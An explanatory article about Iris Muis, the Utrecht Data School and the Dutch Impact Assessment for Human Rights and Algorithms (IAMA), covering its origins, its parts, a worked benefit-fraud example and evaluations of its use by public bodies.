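# Iris Muis and the Dutch Impact Assessment for Human Rights and Algorithms (IAMA)

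## Iris Muis, the Data School and the origins of the assessment

Iris Muis works on data ethics at Utrecht University in the Netherlands. She co-wrote the Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes (IAMA), a structured set of questions that Dutch public bodies work through before they use an algorithm that may affect people's rights. The Dutch Interior Ministry commissioned the assessment, which is called the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) in English. Muis and three colleagues wrote the first version, published in 2021, and she was on the team of five that revised it in February 2026. *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026) describes the revised IAMA as an instrument for discussion and decision-making about both AI and simpler algorithms.

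Muis took a bachelor's degree in law and a master's in Conflict Studies and Human Rights. According to a 2022 interview with the Centre for Digital Humanities, Utrecht University, she became interested in digitisation during her master's, partly as a question of power. She joined the university's Data School in 2015 and became its team leader in September 2022. Her staff page, Utrecht University's *I.M. (Iris) Muis*, now lists her as Knowledge Valorisation Officer in the Humanities IT department ("valorisation" is the usual Dutch term for putting research to use outside the university). A speaker biography, DataFest's *Iris Muis*, describes her as team leader at the Data School. Neither page is dated, and the two titles may well describe the same job.

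### The Data School and its partners

The Data School began in 2013, when students of media and culture at Utrecht wanted to do real research on online platforms but their department could not pay for the extra teaching hours. Mirko Tobias Schäfer, a media scholar, had set up a practical course with a student, Thomas Boeschoten, and they turned to outside partners for funding. The partners also brought research questions and data. By 2022 the group had 10 to 15 people.

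In the same interview, Muis said that the partner must get something it can use at once, such as a report, a workshop or a guide. The academic article comes afterwards, in hours that the partner's contract does not cover. Schäfer, van Es and Muis (2023), in *Investigating the Datafied Society*, call this "entrepreneurial research" and give access as a second reason for it, besides money. Organisations build and use their algorithms out of public view, but a researcher who comes to help can see how they do it.

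The Data School therefore designs tools for government and also earns money from their use. Its page *Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA)* says that organisations can generally run the IAMA on their own, but also offers a training day for their staff and experienced moderators for their sessions. Working with users lets the group see where people struggle with its questions and rewrite them. It also gives the group a stake in wide adoption, and means that much of the evidence about the tools comes from people who built them or ran the sessions. For example, the Data School and a government IT unit carried out the pilots in which government bodies applied the IAMA to 15 algorithms (Centre for Digital Humanities, Utrecht University, 2024).

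Schäfer and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Their projects have to fit the group's research themes and leave it free to publish. The university pays some basic running costs and research time, so the group can turn work down, and sometimes does. They write that relying on contracts alone would create unwanted dependence and tilt research towards the field's current issues. These rules protect the group's freedom to refuse work and to publish, but they do not provide an independent test of whether a tool works.

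### The childcare benefits scandal

The childcare benefits scandal, or *toeslagenaffaire*, made rights a pressing question for Dutch algorithm policy. The tax authority, which also pays out childcare benefit, scored applications with a risk model that raised the scores of applicants without Dutch nationality. Officials then examined the high scorers. Over several years the authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded large repayments from them. The Dutch Data Protection Authority investigated, and Amnesty International published a report, *Xenophobic machines*, in October 2021. Both concluded that the tax authority had violated people's privacy, according to Utrecht University's *IAMA makes careful decision about deployment of algorithms possible*; Amnesty added that the algorithms were discriminatory and violated human rights. Amnesty also pointed out that no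 official had a duty to map the risks to human rights beforehand, and it wanted a binding test both before a system is designed and while it is in use. The Rathenau Instituut judged in *Algoritmes afwegen* (2022) that the affair had made the risks of digital public services painfully visible, including discrimination, breaches of privacy and decisions that citizens cannot understand.

### The Data Ethics Decision Aid

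When the ministry went looking for an assessment, the Data School already had one in use, the Data Ethics Decision Aid (DEDA). DEDA is a workshop around a table-sized poster, in which the people behind a data project discuss its ethical side. Muis has dated it to 2015, while Schäfer and colleagues put the start of development in 2016. *Data Ethics Decision Aid (DEDA)* (Franzke, Muis and Schäfer, 2021), the fullest account, explains the discrepancy. The research goes back to December 2015 and January 2016, when the researchers interviewed eight experts who worked in or for the municipality of Utrecht, and they presented the first stable version of the tool in November 2016.

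Utrecht University's launch notice, *Utrecht Data School develops Data Ethics Decision Aid*, credits the tool to Schäfer and his colleague Aline Franzke, together with data analysts from the city. Muis did not originate it, but co-wrote the 2021 article and co-edited the current handbook.

The designers learned from early prototypes what civil servants would not use. The first resembled a general list of values and rules and gave little guidance on particular projects. A later one included a step in which participants analysed their project using utilitarianism, virtue ethics and other theories. A test group of ten academics handled this well, but civil servants found it too complex and at times confusing, so the designers replaced the step with a comparison between the project and the organisation's own values.

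The *Data Ethics Decision Aid Handbook* (Data School, Utrecht University, 2026) describes how a session runs today. Four to eight people from different disciplines work around a shared poster for three to four hours. One municipal session included data analysts, a data protection officer, a policy adviser, a domain expert, a project manager and an alderwoman. The organiser opens by briefly summarising a real project, and each participant notes down some values. The group then works through the clusters of questions, putting the answers on sticky notes. In the 2020 version, the clusters formed a spiral, so nobody could read every question from one seat and people had to read them aloud to each other. Franzke and colleagues chose this layout to loosen the hierarchy between managers and staff.

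Half of the clusters are technical and cover the sources of the data, the algorithm, anonymisation, visualisation, and access and reuse. The handbook has worked examples for many of them. In one, data on low literacy looks neutral but can act as a proxy for a person's origin. The other half of the clusters covers privacy, bias, communication, the organisation and future scenarios. Here participants might discuss a system that plans police patrols. More patrols in one neighbourhood find more crime there, and the system uses the new reports to send still more patrols. The 2020 question list also covered whether anyone on the team could explain the algorithm to the public, whether citizens could object or opt out, and whether someone might later use the results for a different purpose.

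Towards the end, the participants take out the values they wrote down at the start. Each person sticks their value on the part of the poster where the project reflects it best and explains the choice. Sometimes a value doesn't fit anywhere on the poster. For example, if a group wrote down "transparency" but its answers describe a project that outsiders can't understand, the group has to discuss what to change.

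A session produces a filled-in poster, a written record of the reasoning and a list of action points, which includes any question the group cannot answer. Participants in the 2017 and 2018 workshops ended by deciding whether to continue with the project, and on what conditions. Franzke and colleagues insist that DEDA is not a checklist, and they required a facilitator for an organisation's first session because they saw a risk that groups would postpone the hard questions.

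The main evidence on whether DEDA works is a survey of 136 participants at 12 workshops in 2018 and early 2019. Before and after the session, people rated their agreement with five statements, such as that they could justify their decisions about data processing. Scores rose on all five, most among those who had rated themselves low. But these are people's own estimates of their knowledge, taken on the day, with no comparison group, at workshops that the developers led. Franzke and colleagues acknowledge the self-reporting and their double role, and add that they know too little about how others fare with the tool. The survey supports the claim that DEDA makes people feel better informed, but other methods are needed to find out whether it changes projects. Franzke and colleagues also cite one small study of that kind, with three cases and eight interviews, which found that DEDA structured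 people's reflection and made data ethics concrete.

In 2021 Franzke and colleagues counted over 30 Dutch government organisations as users of the tool. Muis's DataFest biography gives a figure of more than 50. Both figures come from people involved with the tool, and Franzke and colleagues acknowledge that its use is hard to track because anyone can download the poster.

### The commission of 2020

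In 2020 the Interior Ministry issued a general request for an AI impact assessment. Four people wrote the winning proposal: Janneke Gerards, a professor of fundamental rights law; Schäfer, who brought media studies and the experience with DEDA; Arthur Vankan, a consultant in digital technology; and Muis, who had trained in law and human rights. Dialogic, a consultancy, describes itself as a co-developer of the first version, although the IAMA's title page credits only Utrecht University.

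When Muis told the story in 2022, she tied the request to the benefits scandal, but the policy behind it is a little older than the political fallout. In a letter of 10 June 2021, which the Tweede Kamer published under *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2021), the cabinet traced the IAMA to a policy paper of October 2019 on AI, public values and human rights. The IAMA was one of three non-binding aids for public bodies, alongside a guide on non-discrimination and a code for good digital government. The scandal made this existing plan urgent, and the same letter answered several motions in which members of parliament had connected the scandal to the rules for algorithms.

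The work went quickly, which Muis attributed to DEDA. After building a prototype, the team spent four months testing it intensively with several government organisations. In the interview, Muis did not name the organisations or say what the tests changed.

Sources disagree on when version 1 came out. The government web address for the Dutch text contains the date 25 February 2021, but the IAMA cannot have been published that day, because in the letter of 10 June the cabinet still expected it at the end of the month. The address for the English text contains 31 July 2021, but the English edition itself is dated March 2022. In *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten & Algoritmen (IAMA)*, on his own website, Schäfer (2021) gives December 2021. Summer 2021 fits the official record best, but the exact day is uncertain.

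Like DEDA, the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022), the English edition of version 1, is built around a conversation between people with different specialisms, who go through questions in a fixed order and write down their answers and reasons. Muis explained the principle to a magazine, in a remark quoted in the Utrecht University article: "IT, data managers, lawyers, really everyone involved needs to be at the table."

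The IAMA added a legal assessment, in a separate part where the team works out which fundamental rights the algorithm infringes, how seriously, and whether the infringement is justified. A group using DEDA also discusses which laws apply, but it measures its project against its own organisation's values, and an organisation can hold those values loosely or rank efficiency above fairness. Fundamental rights do not depend on what an agency values. They can still be limited with good reason. Utrecht University gives the example of the Dutch coronavirus entry pass, whose limits on people's freedom of movement were held to be justified by the protection of public health.

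### Algorithms, AI systems and rights

The IAMA covers far more than what most people would call AI. *Toelichtingsdocument Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026), the explanatory document for version 2, follows the Netherlands Court of Audit in defining an *algorithm* as a set of rules and instructions that a computer follows automatically when it makes calculations to solve a problem or answer a question. This definition includes a program that matches incoming payments to parking fines.

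*AI system* is a narrower term. The EU AI Act defines it as a machine-based system that can operate with varying degrees of autonomy and may adapt after its introduction. It infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. Gerards and colleagues consider learning from data the core of this definition, but warn that the boundary is still unclear. In fraud detection, for example, if an expert decides that more than three errors in a year should trigger an investigation, the result is an algorithm with a hand-written rule. If the computer works out from past cases which traits go together with fraud, it is a learning system of the kind the Act describes. The person under investigation may not notice any difference, which is a good reason for the IAMA to cover both.

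*Fundamental rights* are rights protected by constitutions, treaties and EU law. The term is broader than the "human rights" in the IAMA's Dutch title because it includes procedural rights and some rights that organisations can hold. Version 2 of the IAMA groups fundamental rights into four clusters: rights relating to the person, freedoms, equality rights and procedural rights.

A *data protection impact assessment* (DPIA) is an older and separate duty. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, an organisation must carry one out before it processes personal data in a way that poses a high risk to people. The ministry's 2022 edition states that a DPIA cannot replace the IAMA, because it deals mainly with personal data, while a decision to use an algorithm involves much else. A patrol-planning system that runs only on crime counts per neighbourhood might not need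 a DPIA, but it could still lead the police to treat the residents of one district unequally. An organisation that has to do both assessments can copy answers from one to the other, such as the statement of purpose.

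## How the assessment works, part by part

Version 2 of the IAMA is a form with four parts of numbered questions and a closing part where the team writes its advice. The team works out why the organisation wants an algorithm, what the algorithm consists of, how staff will use it and which fundamental rights it affects. Gerards and colleagues put the explanations in a separate document, which the team can open when it gets stuck.

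### Setting up the sessions

Four to seven people meet in one room with a moderator. They must include a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer, and the lawyer needs time to research fundamental rights for Part 4. In the explanatory document, Gerards and colleagues add that at least two people should understand the technology well enough to question it, so the group does not depend on one person's word. The moderator keeps time and should have no stake in the case. Someone types each answer on a shared screen, and the group approves it before moving on. If nobody knows the answer, the team records an action point and names someone to follow it up.

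The suggested schedule has a two-hour session for Parts 1 and 2 and another for Part 3 and the first step of Part 4. The lawyer then does the research, and the team meets for a final hour to finish. The second session covers 27 questions in 120 minutes, or about four and a half minutes each, so the team has little time to look things up. The explanatory document allows slightly more time, with six hours in total and a week or two between sessions. It also warns that a team without a clear description of the algorithm's purpose and general working will soon get stuck. Ideally, the sessions take place before the organisation starts using the algorithm, while it can still change the design.

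### Part 1: why?

The team starts with the problem and the goal. The goal has to be concrete, because the team will later measure the algorithm against it. "Protecting national security" is too vague on its own, but a team can test a goal such as automatically mapping the indicators of terrorism risk at particular locations. Goals can also be financial, such as cutting the workload enough to need four fewer full-time staff next year. The team then lists up to six public values that the algorithm may promote and up to six that it may harm.

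Part 1 can also end a project before anyone discusses the technology. The organisation may not use a system that the EU AI Act prohibits, such as one that manipulates people in harmful ways. If the algorithm will interfere in people's lives, the task it serves needs a clear legal basis, and some interferences with constitutional rights need an act of parliament. Purely internal processes are exempt. The team also records who is responsible for development, use and maintenance, and who is ultimately accountable. If the organisation cannot secure these responsibilities, it may not use the algorithm.

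The last question is about an exit strategy. Organisations sometimes get so far into a project that stopping seems impossible, so Gerards and colleagues want at least an outline of the strategy written down beforehand.

### Part 2: what?

The questions in Part 2 depend on whether a person wrote the algorithm's rules or a computer learned them from data. For hand-written rules, the team explains where they came from, which assumptions and biases they contain, and whether every indicator is necessary. For a self-learning algorithm, the team examines the training and test data, including how closely they resemble the situations where the organisation will use it. If a system combines several algorithms, the team fills in Part 2 for each one, starting with the last in the chain because it is closest to the policy goal.

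The explanatory document has a good example of why balanced data are not enough to prevent bias. A neural network trained on equal numbers of husky and wolf photos learned to tell the animals apart by the background, because the wolves more often stood on grass and the huskies in snow. Bias can also enter through a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the organisation wants to know. If an organisation estimates people's risk of becoming unfit for work from their career breaks, women will get higher scores because they take longer leave when they have children.

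The team next chooses a measure of quality and decides what score is good enough. An overall score can hide the errors that matter most. For example, a test for a fatal disease may be 99% accurate and still miss people who then die. The team therefore considers how false positives (cases that the algorithm wrongly flags) and false negatives (cases that it wrongly passes over) would each affect the people concerned. It has to consider these errors before launch, because officials may never discover some of them afterwards. If an algorithm selects files for a manual check, nobody looks at the files it left out. The explanatory document's table swaps the two labels used in the text beside it, so describing each error in words is safer.

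Part 2 closes with data security and, for an algorithm from an outside developer, agreements about ownership and maintenance.

### Part 3: how?

Gerards and colleagues start Part 3 from the view that harm comes from how people use an algorithm and what they decide based on its output, not from the algorithm in isolation. The team doing the assessment describes the whole process, including when, where and how often the algorithm will run, and looks for side effects elsewhere. Dutch cities found one when they introduced cars that scan number plates to check parking. The scanners could not recognise a disabled person's parking card behind the windscreen, so cities set up databases in which cardholders had to register their plates. Each city has its own database and rules, and a disabled driver who visits several cities now carries a burden that used to fall on the municipality.

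The questions about staff cover whether they can depart from the algorithm's output, whether they know enough to do so, and whether they might lose skills by relying on it. A person's role in the process must be more than symbolic. The team also plans what to tell colleagues and the public. Experts such as regulators want technical detail, but most citizens need to know roughly how the system reaches a decision and where to take their questions.

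The team then arranges monitoring and an easy way for staff and affected people to report problems. It considers whether the organisation might come to use the algorithm for another purpose, as when an employer installs entry badges for security and later uses them to catch latecomers. Finally, it lists the groups that the algorithm affects, the harms and benefits for each, and whether people can have a say or opt out. It must also consider the combined effect of many similar algorithms. For example, if chatbots replace staff across government, citizens may find it harder to reach a person, even though one chatbot may do little harm.

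### Part 4: fundamental rights

In Part 4, the team brainstorms which rights the algorithm could harm or protect, then narrows the list to realistic effects. Three kinds of rights almost always come up: equal treatment, the protection of personal data, and procedural rights, including good administration. As a rule of thumb, the team adds one or two others that fit the policy field. For an algorithm that searches social media for calls to disorder, these would be freedom of expression and the freedom to demonstrate. If the team has already dealt with a risk in Parts 1 to 3, for example by removing bias from the data, it can note that here.

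The lawyer then looks for specific legislation and case law on each right, including the AI Act, data protection law, the equal treatment acts and the rules of the policy field. It makes sense to check these first, because lawmakers and courts have often settled how far government may go, and a project team should not reopen the matter. Criminal procedure and administrative law will probably be enough for an algorithm that helps to set fines, but the Energy Act contains little about rights, so a team whose algorithm helps to set energy prices may have to continue. Gaps are also common in equal treatment law, since the acts do not always cover one-sided government decisions such as fines and permits. The constitution and human rights treaties still apply, but their wording is general.

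The team rates the severity of the infringement only if the law leaves the matter open. The rating combines two judgements. The first is how important the affected aspect of the right is, which depends on how close it is to the reason for having the right. The core of privacy, for example, is personal autonomy and dignity. Sexual identity is close to that core, while the freedom to let a dog off the lead in the park is far from it. The second judgement is how severely the algorithm restricts this aspect, and in particular how much of the right people can still exercise.

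A shallow interference with a minor aspect is *light*, and a deep interference near the core is *serious*. Mixed cases usually come out as *medium*. The explanatory document works through two examples:

- **A cycling app** suggests quieter routes through a city. It touches on autonomy, but choosing a route is a minor aspect of privacy and the cyclist can ignore the advice. The infringement is light.
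- **A blood donor algorithm** uses data about people's sexual behaviour to estimate the risk of infection. Giving blood is itself of medium importance, but here people have to disclose something intimate and may face exclusion because of it. Anyone whom the algorithm rejects cannot donate at all. The infringement is serious.

Unequal treatment on a protected ground such as race, sex or religion is an exception to this method. It nearly always counts as serious, whatever other interests are involved.

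A serious rating raises the standard of proof for the next two tests, though it does not rule the algorithm out. In the effectiveness test, the team judges whether the algorithm will reach the goals from Part 1. It can accept a lot of uncertainty if the infringement is light, but needs thorough research if it is serious. In the necessity test, the team looks for less harmful means and for changes that would reduce the harm. For blood donors, a questionnaire would invade privacy about as much as the algorithm, but a reliable laboratory test would be better for their rights, so the organisation should choose the laboratory test even if it costs somewhat more.

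At the end of each test, the team decides whether using the algorithm is reasonable given the severity. If the answer is no, the team stops and the project goes back to the design stage.

### Part 5: the advice

Lawyers may miss the last step of a classic proportionality test, the balancing of interests, in Part 4. Gerards and colleagues moved it to the closing part, where the team can also weigh interests that are not rights, such as cost and environmental impact. (The instructions for Part 4 still point to a section 4.6, which does not exist.)

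The team lists the interests that the algorithm serves and those it harms, and judges how concrete and weighty each one is. For the benefits, the team also judges how likely they are and whether the algorithm is necessary to achieve them. The form has no question about how likely the harms are, which makes it a little harder to dismiss a harm as improbable.

The team then writes its advice on whether to use the algorithm and on what conditions. It also lists the residual risks, those that remain after all the planned measures. A responsible official or politician makes the decision and must deliberately accept or reject these risks.

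### An invented example: checking benefit files

In a hypothetical city, 10,000 people receive benefits, and 200 of them have errors in their files. The city can investigate 500 files a year. A self-learning algorithm flags 500, of which 100 contain errors, so the city investigates 400 people without cause and misses the other 100 errors. If it picked 500 files at random, it would find about 10 errors and investigate 490 people without cause.

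The algorithm is thus ten times as good as chance at finding errors, although four out of five flags are wrong. Its overall accuracy is 95%, lower than the 98% an algorithm would score by flagging nobody. In Part 2, the team therefore looks at the harm each kind of mistake causes. A wrongly flagged person has to hand over bank statements and may get a home visit. A missed error can also hurt the recipient, because the debt keeps growing until someone finds the error.

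Now suppose that 2,000 of the recipients belong to ethnic minorities and that errors are as common among them as among other recipients. The algorithm does not use ethnicity, but it does use the number of times a person has moved house, and people from minorities have moved more often. Half of the 400 needless investigations are of minority recipients. A minority recipient with a correct file has a 10.2% chance of being investigated, compared with 2.6% for other recipients with correct files.

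In Part 4, the lawyer finds that the legal ban on ethnic discrimination covers social security. To help with measuring the problem, the team can use NTA 8047, a technical agreement on managing bias and discrimination in profiling algorithms, which the Dutch government website Digital Government announced in July 2026. Suppose the law is still unclear about this model. The team rates the infringement as serious because the unequal treatment follows a protected ground. It decides that a tool with so many wrong flags is not effective enough to justify the infringement, so it answers "no" and sends the project back.

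The data scientists remove the indicator about moving house and test the model again.

| 500 investigations chosen by | Errors found | People investigated without cause | Chance of a needless investigation: minorities / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 10 | 490 | 5% / 5% |
| First model | 100 | 400 | 10.2% / 2.6% |
| Revised model | 80 | 420 | 4.3% / 4.3% |

In the second round, the main remaining infringement is of privacy. The team rates it as medium because payments continue during an investigation and people can easily correct a mistake. The team also finds a milder tool, a yearly letter asking recipients to check their own details, which may prevent some errors but not all.

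The team advises a one-year trial of the revised model. The letter goes out first, officials phone people before asking for documents, and the city does not stop anyone's benefit because of a flag alone. It also checks a random sample of unflagged files to learn what the model misses. The remaining risks are about 420 needless investigations and 120 missed errors a year, which the alderman responsible for benefits must accept or reject. With the revised model, the city finds 20 fewer errors and investigates 20 more people without cause, in return for equal treatment. No formula can prove this choice right, although most people would probably make it.

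### How version 2 differs from version 1

Users of version 1 wanted fewer questions, and Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026), who evaluated completed assessments for the ministry, also recommended shortening the IAMA. Version 2 appeared after they had drafted their report. Version 2 has more numbered questions than version 1, although Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026) describes it as simplified and Gerards and colleagues call it streamlined.

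| Part | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 2, shortest full route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Why? | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 2. What? | 23 | 18 | 14 |
| 3. How? | 19 | 25 | 25 |
| 4. Fundamental rights | 7 | 16 | 7 |
| Total | 57 | 68 | 55 |

The total of 68 leaves out the three closing tasks. A team assessing a single algorithm can skip either the three questions about hand-written rules or the four about self-learning models. It can also skip the nine on severity, effectiveness and necessity if specific law settles the matter. The shortest route, for an algorithm with hand-written rules, has 55 questions, only two fewer than version 1. A team with a self-learning model has to answer 65 if specific law doesn't settle the matter. These counts are a rough guide to the work involved, since many questions in both versions have several parts.

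The document itself did become simpler. The English edition of version 1 from the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations runs to 99 pages, with explanations and references to other tools between the questions. The question document of version 2 has 52 pages. Version 1 also covered data and the algorithm in separate halves of Part 2, whereas version 2 has different routes for hand-written and self-learning algorithms. Organisations do not have to redo assessments they completed with version 1.

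With the new layout, a busy team may never see the advice on whom to invite. Version 1 listed the people who should help answer each question, and suggested a citizen panel or an interest group for the questions about the problem, the goals and the public values. In version 2, the advice is in the explanatory document.

### General-purpose and generative AI

The IAMA works best for an algorithm with one purpose and a known history, and a chatbot built on a large language model usually has neither. The organisation nearly always buys the model from a supplier and cannot find out what data went into it, how it was trained or which biases resulted, so the team cannot properly answer the questions about training data in Part 2. Staff can also use the same chatbot to summarise letters, draft decisions or answer questions about the law, so the team has no fixed goal against which to measure its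 effectiveness.

The explanatory document advises teams to define concrete uses, each with its own goal, before they begin, and to discuss how to keep staff to those uses. The supplier can provide documentation or join the session on Part 2. Since the team cannot inspect the training data, it should assume that the model is biased and examine the output instead. An image generator, for instance, tends to depict nurses as women and builders as men. A team can have people mark a chatbot's answers as right or wrong, or as helpful or unhelpful, and then count errors as it would for any other algorithm. The team lists any remaining bias as a residual risk.

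This is sensible advice, but it changes what the assessment covers. A team that has examined a chatbot for summarising letters has learned little about using the same chatbot for legal advice. Testing the output also takes far longer than a two-hour session, so someone has to do it beforehand. If the supplier updates the model, the results may no longer hold.

### Judging one's own project

Gerards and colleagues write in the closing part that weighing interests can never be completely rational. Nobody can objectively measure an interest's weight, or compare unlike things such as privacy and cost savings on one scale. The severity rating has the same limit. According to the explanatory document, team members agree on it through discussion, so two careful teams could rate the same algorithm differently.

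This matters more because the organisation judges its own project. The people who want the algorithm set its goal, choose the measure of quality, rate the harm and write the advice, which then goes to someone in the same organisation. People affected by the algorithm may take part, but the instructions do not require it. Blijden and colleagues concluded that teams still too often fill in the form from the organisation's perspective. A moderator with no stake in the project can make sure that a sceptical colleague is heard, but does not decide anything.

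The safeguards are the written reasons and the responsible official or politician. If the alderman in the invented case accepts 420 needless investigations, a council member can later ask why, and the alderman cannot claim that nobody mentioned them. A numerical score would be no more objective, because someone would still have to choose the weights, and that choice would be harder to see. But written reasons help outsiders only if they have access to them, and publication is optional under the instructions.

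Self-assessment is easier to justify for the value judgements than for the facts. Someone has to decide how many needless investigations are acceptable, and an accountable politician is a reasonable choice. An independent tester could check whether the algorithm wrongly flags 400 people or 800, and whether they come disproportionately from one group, but the IAMA does not require the organisation to consult one.

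## What happened when Dutch public bodies used it

Most of the evidence about the IAMA in practice comes from two studies of version 1. In one, moderators took teams through the questions for 15 algorithms and then asked them what they thought. In the other, consultants graded the answers in ten completed forms. Neither study tracked how the algorithms later affected people.

### The 15 pilots

The Interior Ministry wanted more public bodies, especially municipalities, to try the IAMA and give feedback. It commissioned the Data School and the Rijks ICT Gilde, a group of government technology specialists, to guide organisations through the questions in 2023. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

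The organisers first invited only municipalities to the pilots, but too few applied. They then invited other public bodies and still had trouble filling the places. Straatman and colleagues suggest several reasons. Many organisations didn't know about the IAMA or saw no urgency. Some may have had no suitable algorithm, and others had one but no internal support for examining it. Several keen organisations had no staff to spare until 2024.

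Eight of the 15 pilots took place in municipalities, two of them in The Hague. The other participants were the tax authority, the military police, the digital services agency Logius, the Education Inspectorate, two provinces and the Open State Foundation, which had not quite finished its pilot when the report appeared. The tax authority had also helped test the prototype in early 2021, along with Amsterdam, Rotterdam and the National Office for Identity Data.

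A pilot normally consisted of five hours of sessions, usually spread over two or three days, and a short evaluation with a standard questionnaire. The Data School's moderators mostly did not contribute to the content and usually had no access to the completed document. The guild told participants at the intake that they would not complete a full, in-depth assessment during the pilot. The pilots therefore show how participants experienced the sessions, but not how good their answers were.

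Participants liked the conversation most. According to Straatman and colleagues, people who had doubted the IAMA's usefulness were "always positively surprised". In *FRAIA in Action*, the Government of the Netherlands' interview about the pilots, the guild's Giulia Bössenecker said that employees from different disciplines often knew little about each other's fields and enjoyed hearing how colleagues had made decisions about the algorithm. Outside developers who attended also found the sessions instructive, but several pointed out that they would have to charge the client for their time.

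The difficulties often began with choosing an algorithm. Some organisations couldn't tell whether a piece of software counted as one, or whether it affected anyone's rights. Several wrongly believed that the IAMA was only for high-risk AI systems. The IAMA is partly meant to establish whether an algorithm affects rights, but few organisations want to spend five hours on it if the algorithm turns out not to. One organisation suggested starting with Part 4 and stopping there if no rights were at stake. Straatman and colleagues rejected this because Part 4 builds on the earlier parts, and recommended a short preliminary scan instead.

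Almost all the organisations brought an algorithm they had already built or put into use. Their teams spent part of the sessions on questions developers had settled weeks or months earlier, when changes would have been easier.

Five hours was plenty for many of the algorithms but too short for several others. Moderators from the guild found that teams often had time to discuss data quality or performance only in the abstract, but those from the Data School thought that deeper research was the organisation's own job and that the sessions could prompt it. This is a reasonable way to divide the work if someone does the research afterwards, but the pilots did not include a check on whether anyone did.

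Attendance ranged from three to twenty people. Organisations usually assumed that everyone on version 1's list of roles had to come, including people they didn't employ. When only the essential staff attended, there was little discussion of some topics and few critical questions. In the largest groups, only a few people talked. One participant said, "I have been told to attend these sessions, but I don't really understand why." The authors could not agree on an ideal size, but recommended four to eight people as a rule.

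Participants also didn't know when they had answered a question well enough. Version 1 gave no guidance, and the right amount of detail depends on who will read the document. Some organisations had not thought beforehand about who would read it, who would own it, or whether anyone would base a decision on it. Straatman and colleagues worried that teams would treat the questions as boxes to tick. They stressed that a good outcome does not amount to approval, although a bad one is a reason to change or stop an algorithm.

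Besides the preliminary scan, the report recommended deciding in advance what the document was for and who owned it, and using a moderator with no stake in the project. It also recommended combining the IAMA with the DPIA, since most organisations found that they overlapped. A small municipality has few risky algorithms, so training its own moderator may not be worth the cost. The report therefore suggested a government-wide pool of moderators, and proposed that municipalities with the same algorithm share their work.

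The report's praise for the IAMA deserves some caution. Participants volunteered and chose their own cases, and Straatman and colleagues acknowledge that this made very risky or controversial algorithms less likely to be included. Two of the seven authors, Straatman and Muis, worked for the group that made the IAMA, and the organisations that moderated the sessions also collected the feedback on them. The report uses words like "some" and "most" instead of counts, so readers can't tell how many participants were pleased. The complaints are more convincing because the authors had little reason to exaggerate them.

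Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab, who had no part in making the IAMA, heard similar complaints about other pilots, in national institutions. In *Human rights in AI impact assessment*, they report that legal and privacy officers joined late and that filling in the form took much longer than planned. Data scientists found the questions about bias too vague because they included no specific metrics. Teams also struggled to weigh an alternative that was slightly less effective but less intrusive, and it was unclear who should make that judgement. The evidence is thin, as it seems to come from interviews with two data scientists.

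### Ten completed assessments

Blijden and colleagues, of the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners, filled part of the gap left by the pilots by reading what teams had written. The ministry invited dozens of organisations to take part, on condition that the report would not identify them. Five responded, supplying ten completed IAMAs, for algorithms ranging from simple decision trees to generative AI, and six privacy assessments. The researchers graded the 570 answers in the IAMAs and interviewed the organisations, one of which replied in writing.

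An answer was "complete" if it covered every element of the question with reasons, "sufficient" if it covered the main elements with little support, and "incomplete" if it was missing, irrelevant or too vague. Most of the remaining answers were unreadable because some organisations had saved the form in a way that cut off the text.

| Part of version 1 | Complete | Sufficient | Incomplete | Not graded |
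|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Why? | 54% | 14% | 27% | 5% |
| 2. What? | 37% | 18% | 39% | 7% |
| 3. How? | 57% | 19% | 18% | 6% |
| 4. Fundamental rights | 46% | 11% | 35% | 7% |

Of the 570 answers in the ten forms, a little under half were complete and about three in ten were incomplete. Four of the forms were of high quality, with full, reasoned answers to the great majority of questions. The other six had many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often just a few keywords.

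Blijden and colleagues graded generously in one respect, giving credit for information that appeared only in a privacy assessment. They could judge whether an answer fitted the question and was consistent with the rest of the form, but not whether it was true, so a well-argued answer with the wrong error rate would still count as complete.

Some of the answers were weak. Teams recorded who had checked the quality of the data, but not what the check had found. When asked how open the organisation could be about the algorithm, several wrote only "very open". Many treated bias as a matter of data quality, as if accurate data could not be biased. Part 2 also repeated some questions, and teams often skipped the second version or referred back to the first.

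In three of the ten forms, the researchers could not work out what problem the algorithm was supposed to solve. This weakness in Part 1 also undermines the necessity test in Part 4.

All five organisations found Part 4 the hardest. Most had no human rights lawyer, and only one could afford specialist advice from outside. They knew much more about privacy law, on which regulators publish guidance, and their privacy assessments reflected this. All were reasonably to excellently completed, and a thorough one sometimes accompanied a hastily written IAMA.

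In their legal reasoning, teams most often left the necessity test unfinished, mainly because they had not examined alternatives or ways to reduce the harm. Some argued that the algorithm was effective because it improved on the old way of working, without showing that it could achieve the goal. In the better forms, teams tied each right to a specific legal provision, backed their claims about effectiveness with evidence, and considered other designs and solutions without technology.

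Teams also tended to write from the organisation's point of view. The questions concern the effects on citizens, but participants often turned to the benefits for their own department and, in Part 4, to the rights that the algorithm might promote. Involving many disciplines worked fairly well for the earlier parts but less well for Part 4. An IT manager and a policy adviser can correct each other's assumptions about a process, but that doesn't help much if neither knows the case law or has ever been subject to the algorithm.

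A moderator does not solve this problem. Four of the five organisations had appointed one, three of them from outside. The moderators mostly kept the sessions on track, so Blijden and colleagues could not always link this help to better answers. They recommended guidelines and example answers, ideally for particular fields such as fraud or education. The lawyer's research time in version 2 should help if the organisation has a lawyer who knows the subject, but the evaluation covered only version 1.

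The IAMA did, however, start an ethical discussion in all five organisations. They told the researchers that they had rarely or never had such conversations before, and several were hiring data ethicists. Blijden and colleagues warn against judging an IAMA only by the completed form, because a team may have had a careful discussion but written little of it down, or one specialist may have filled in an excellent form while colleagues paid no attention.

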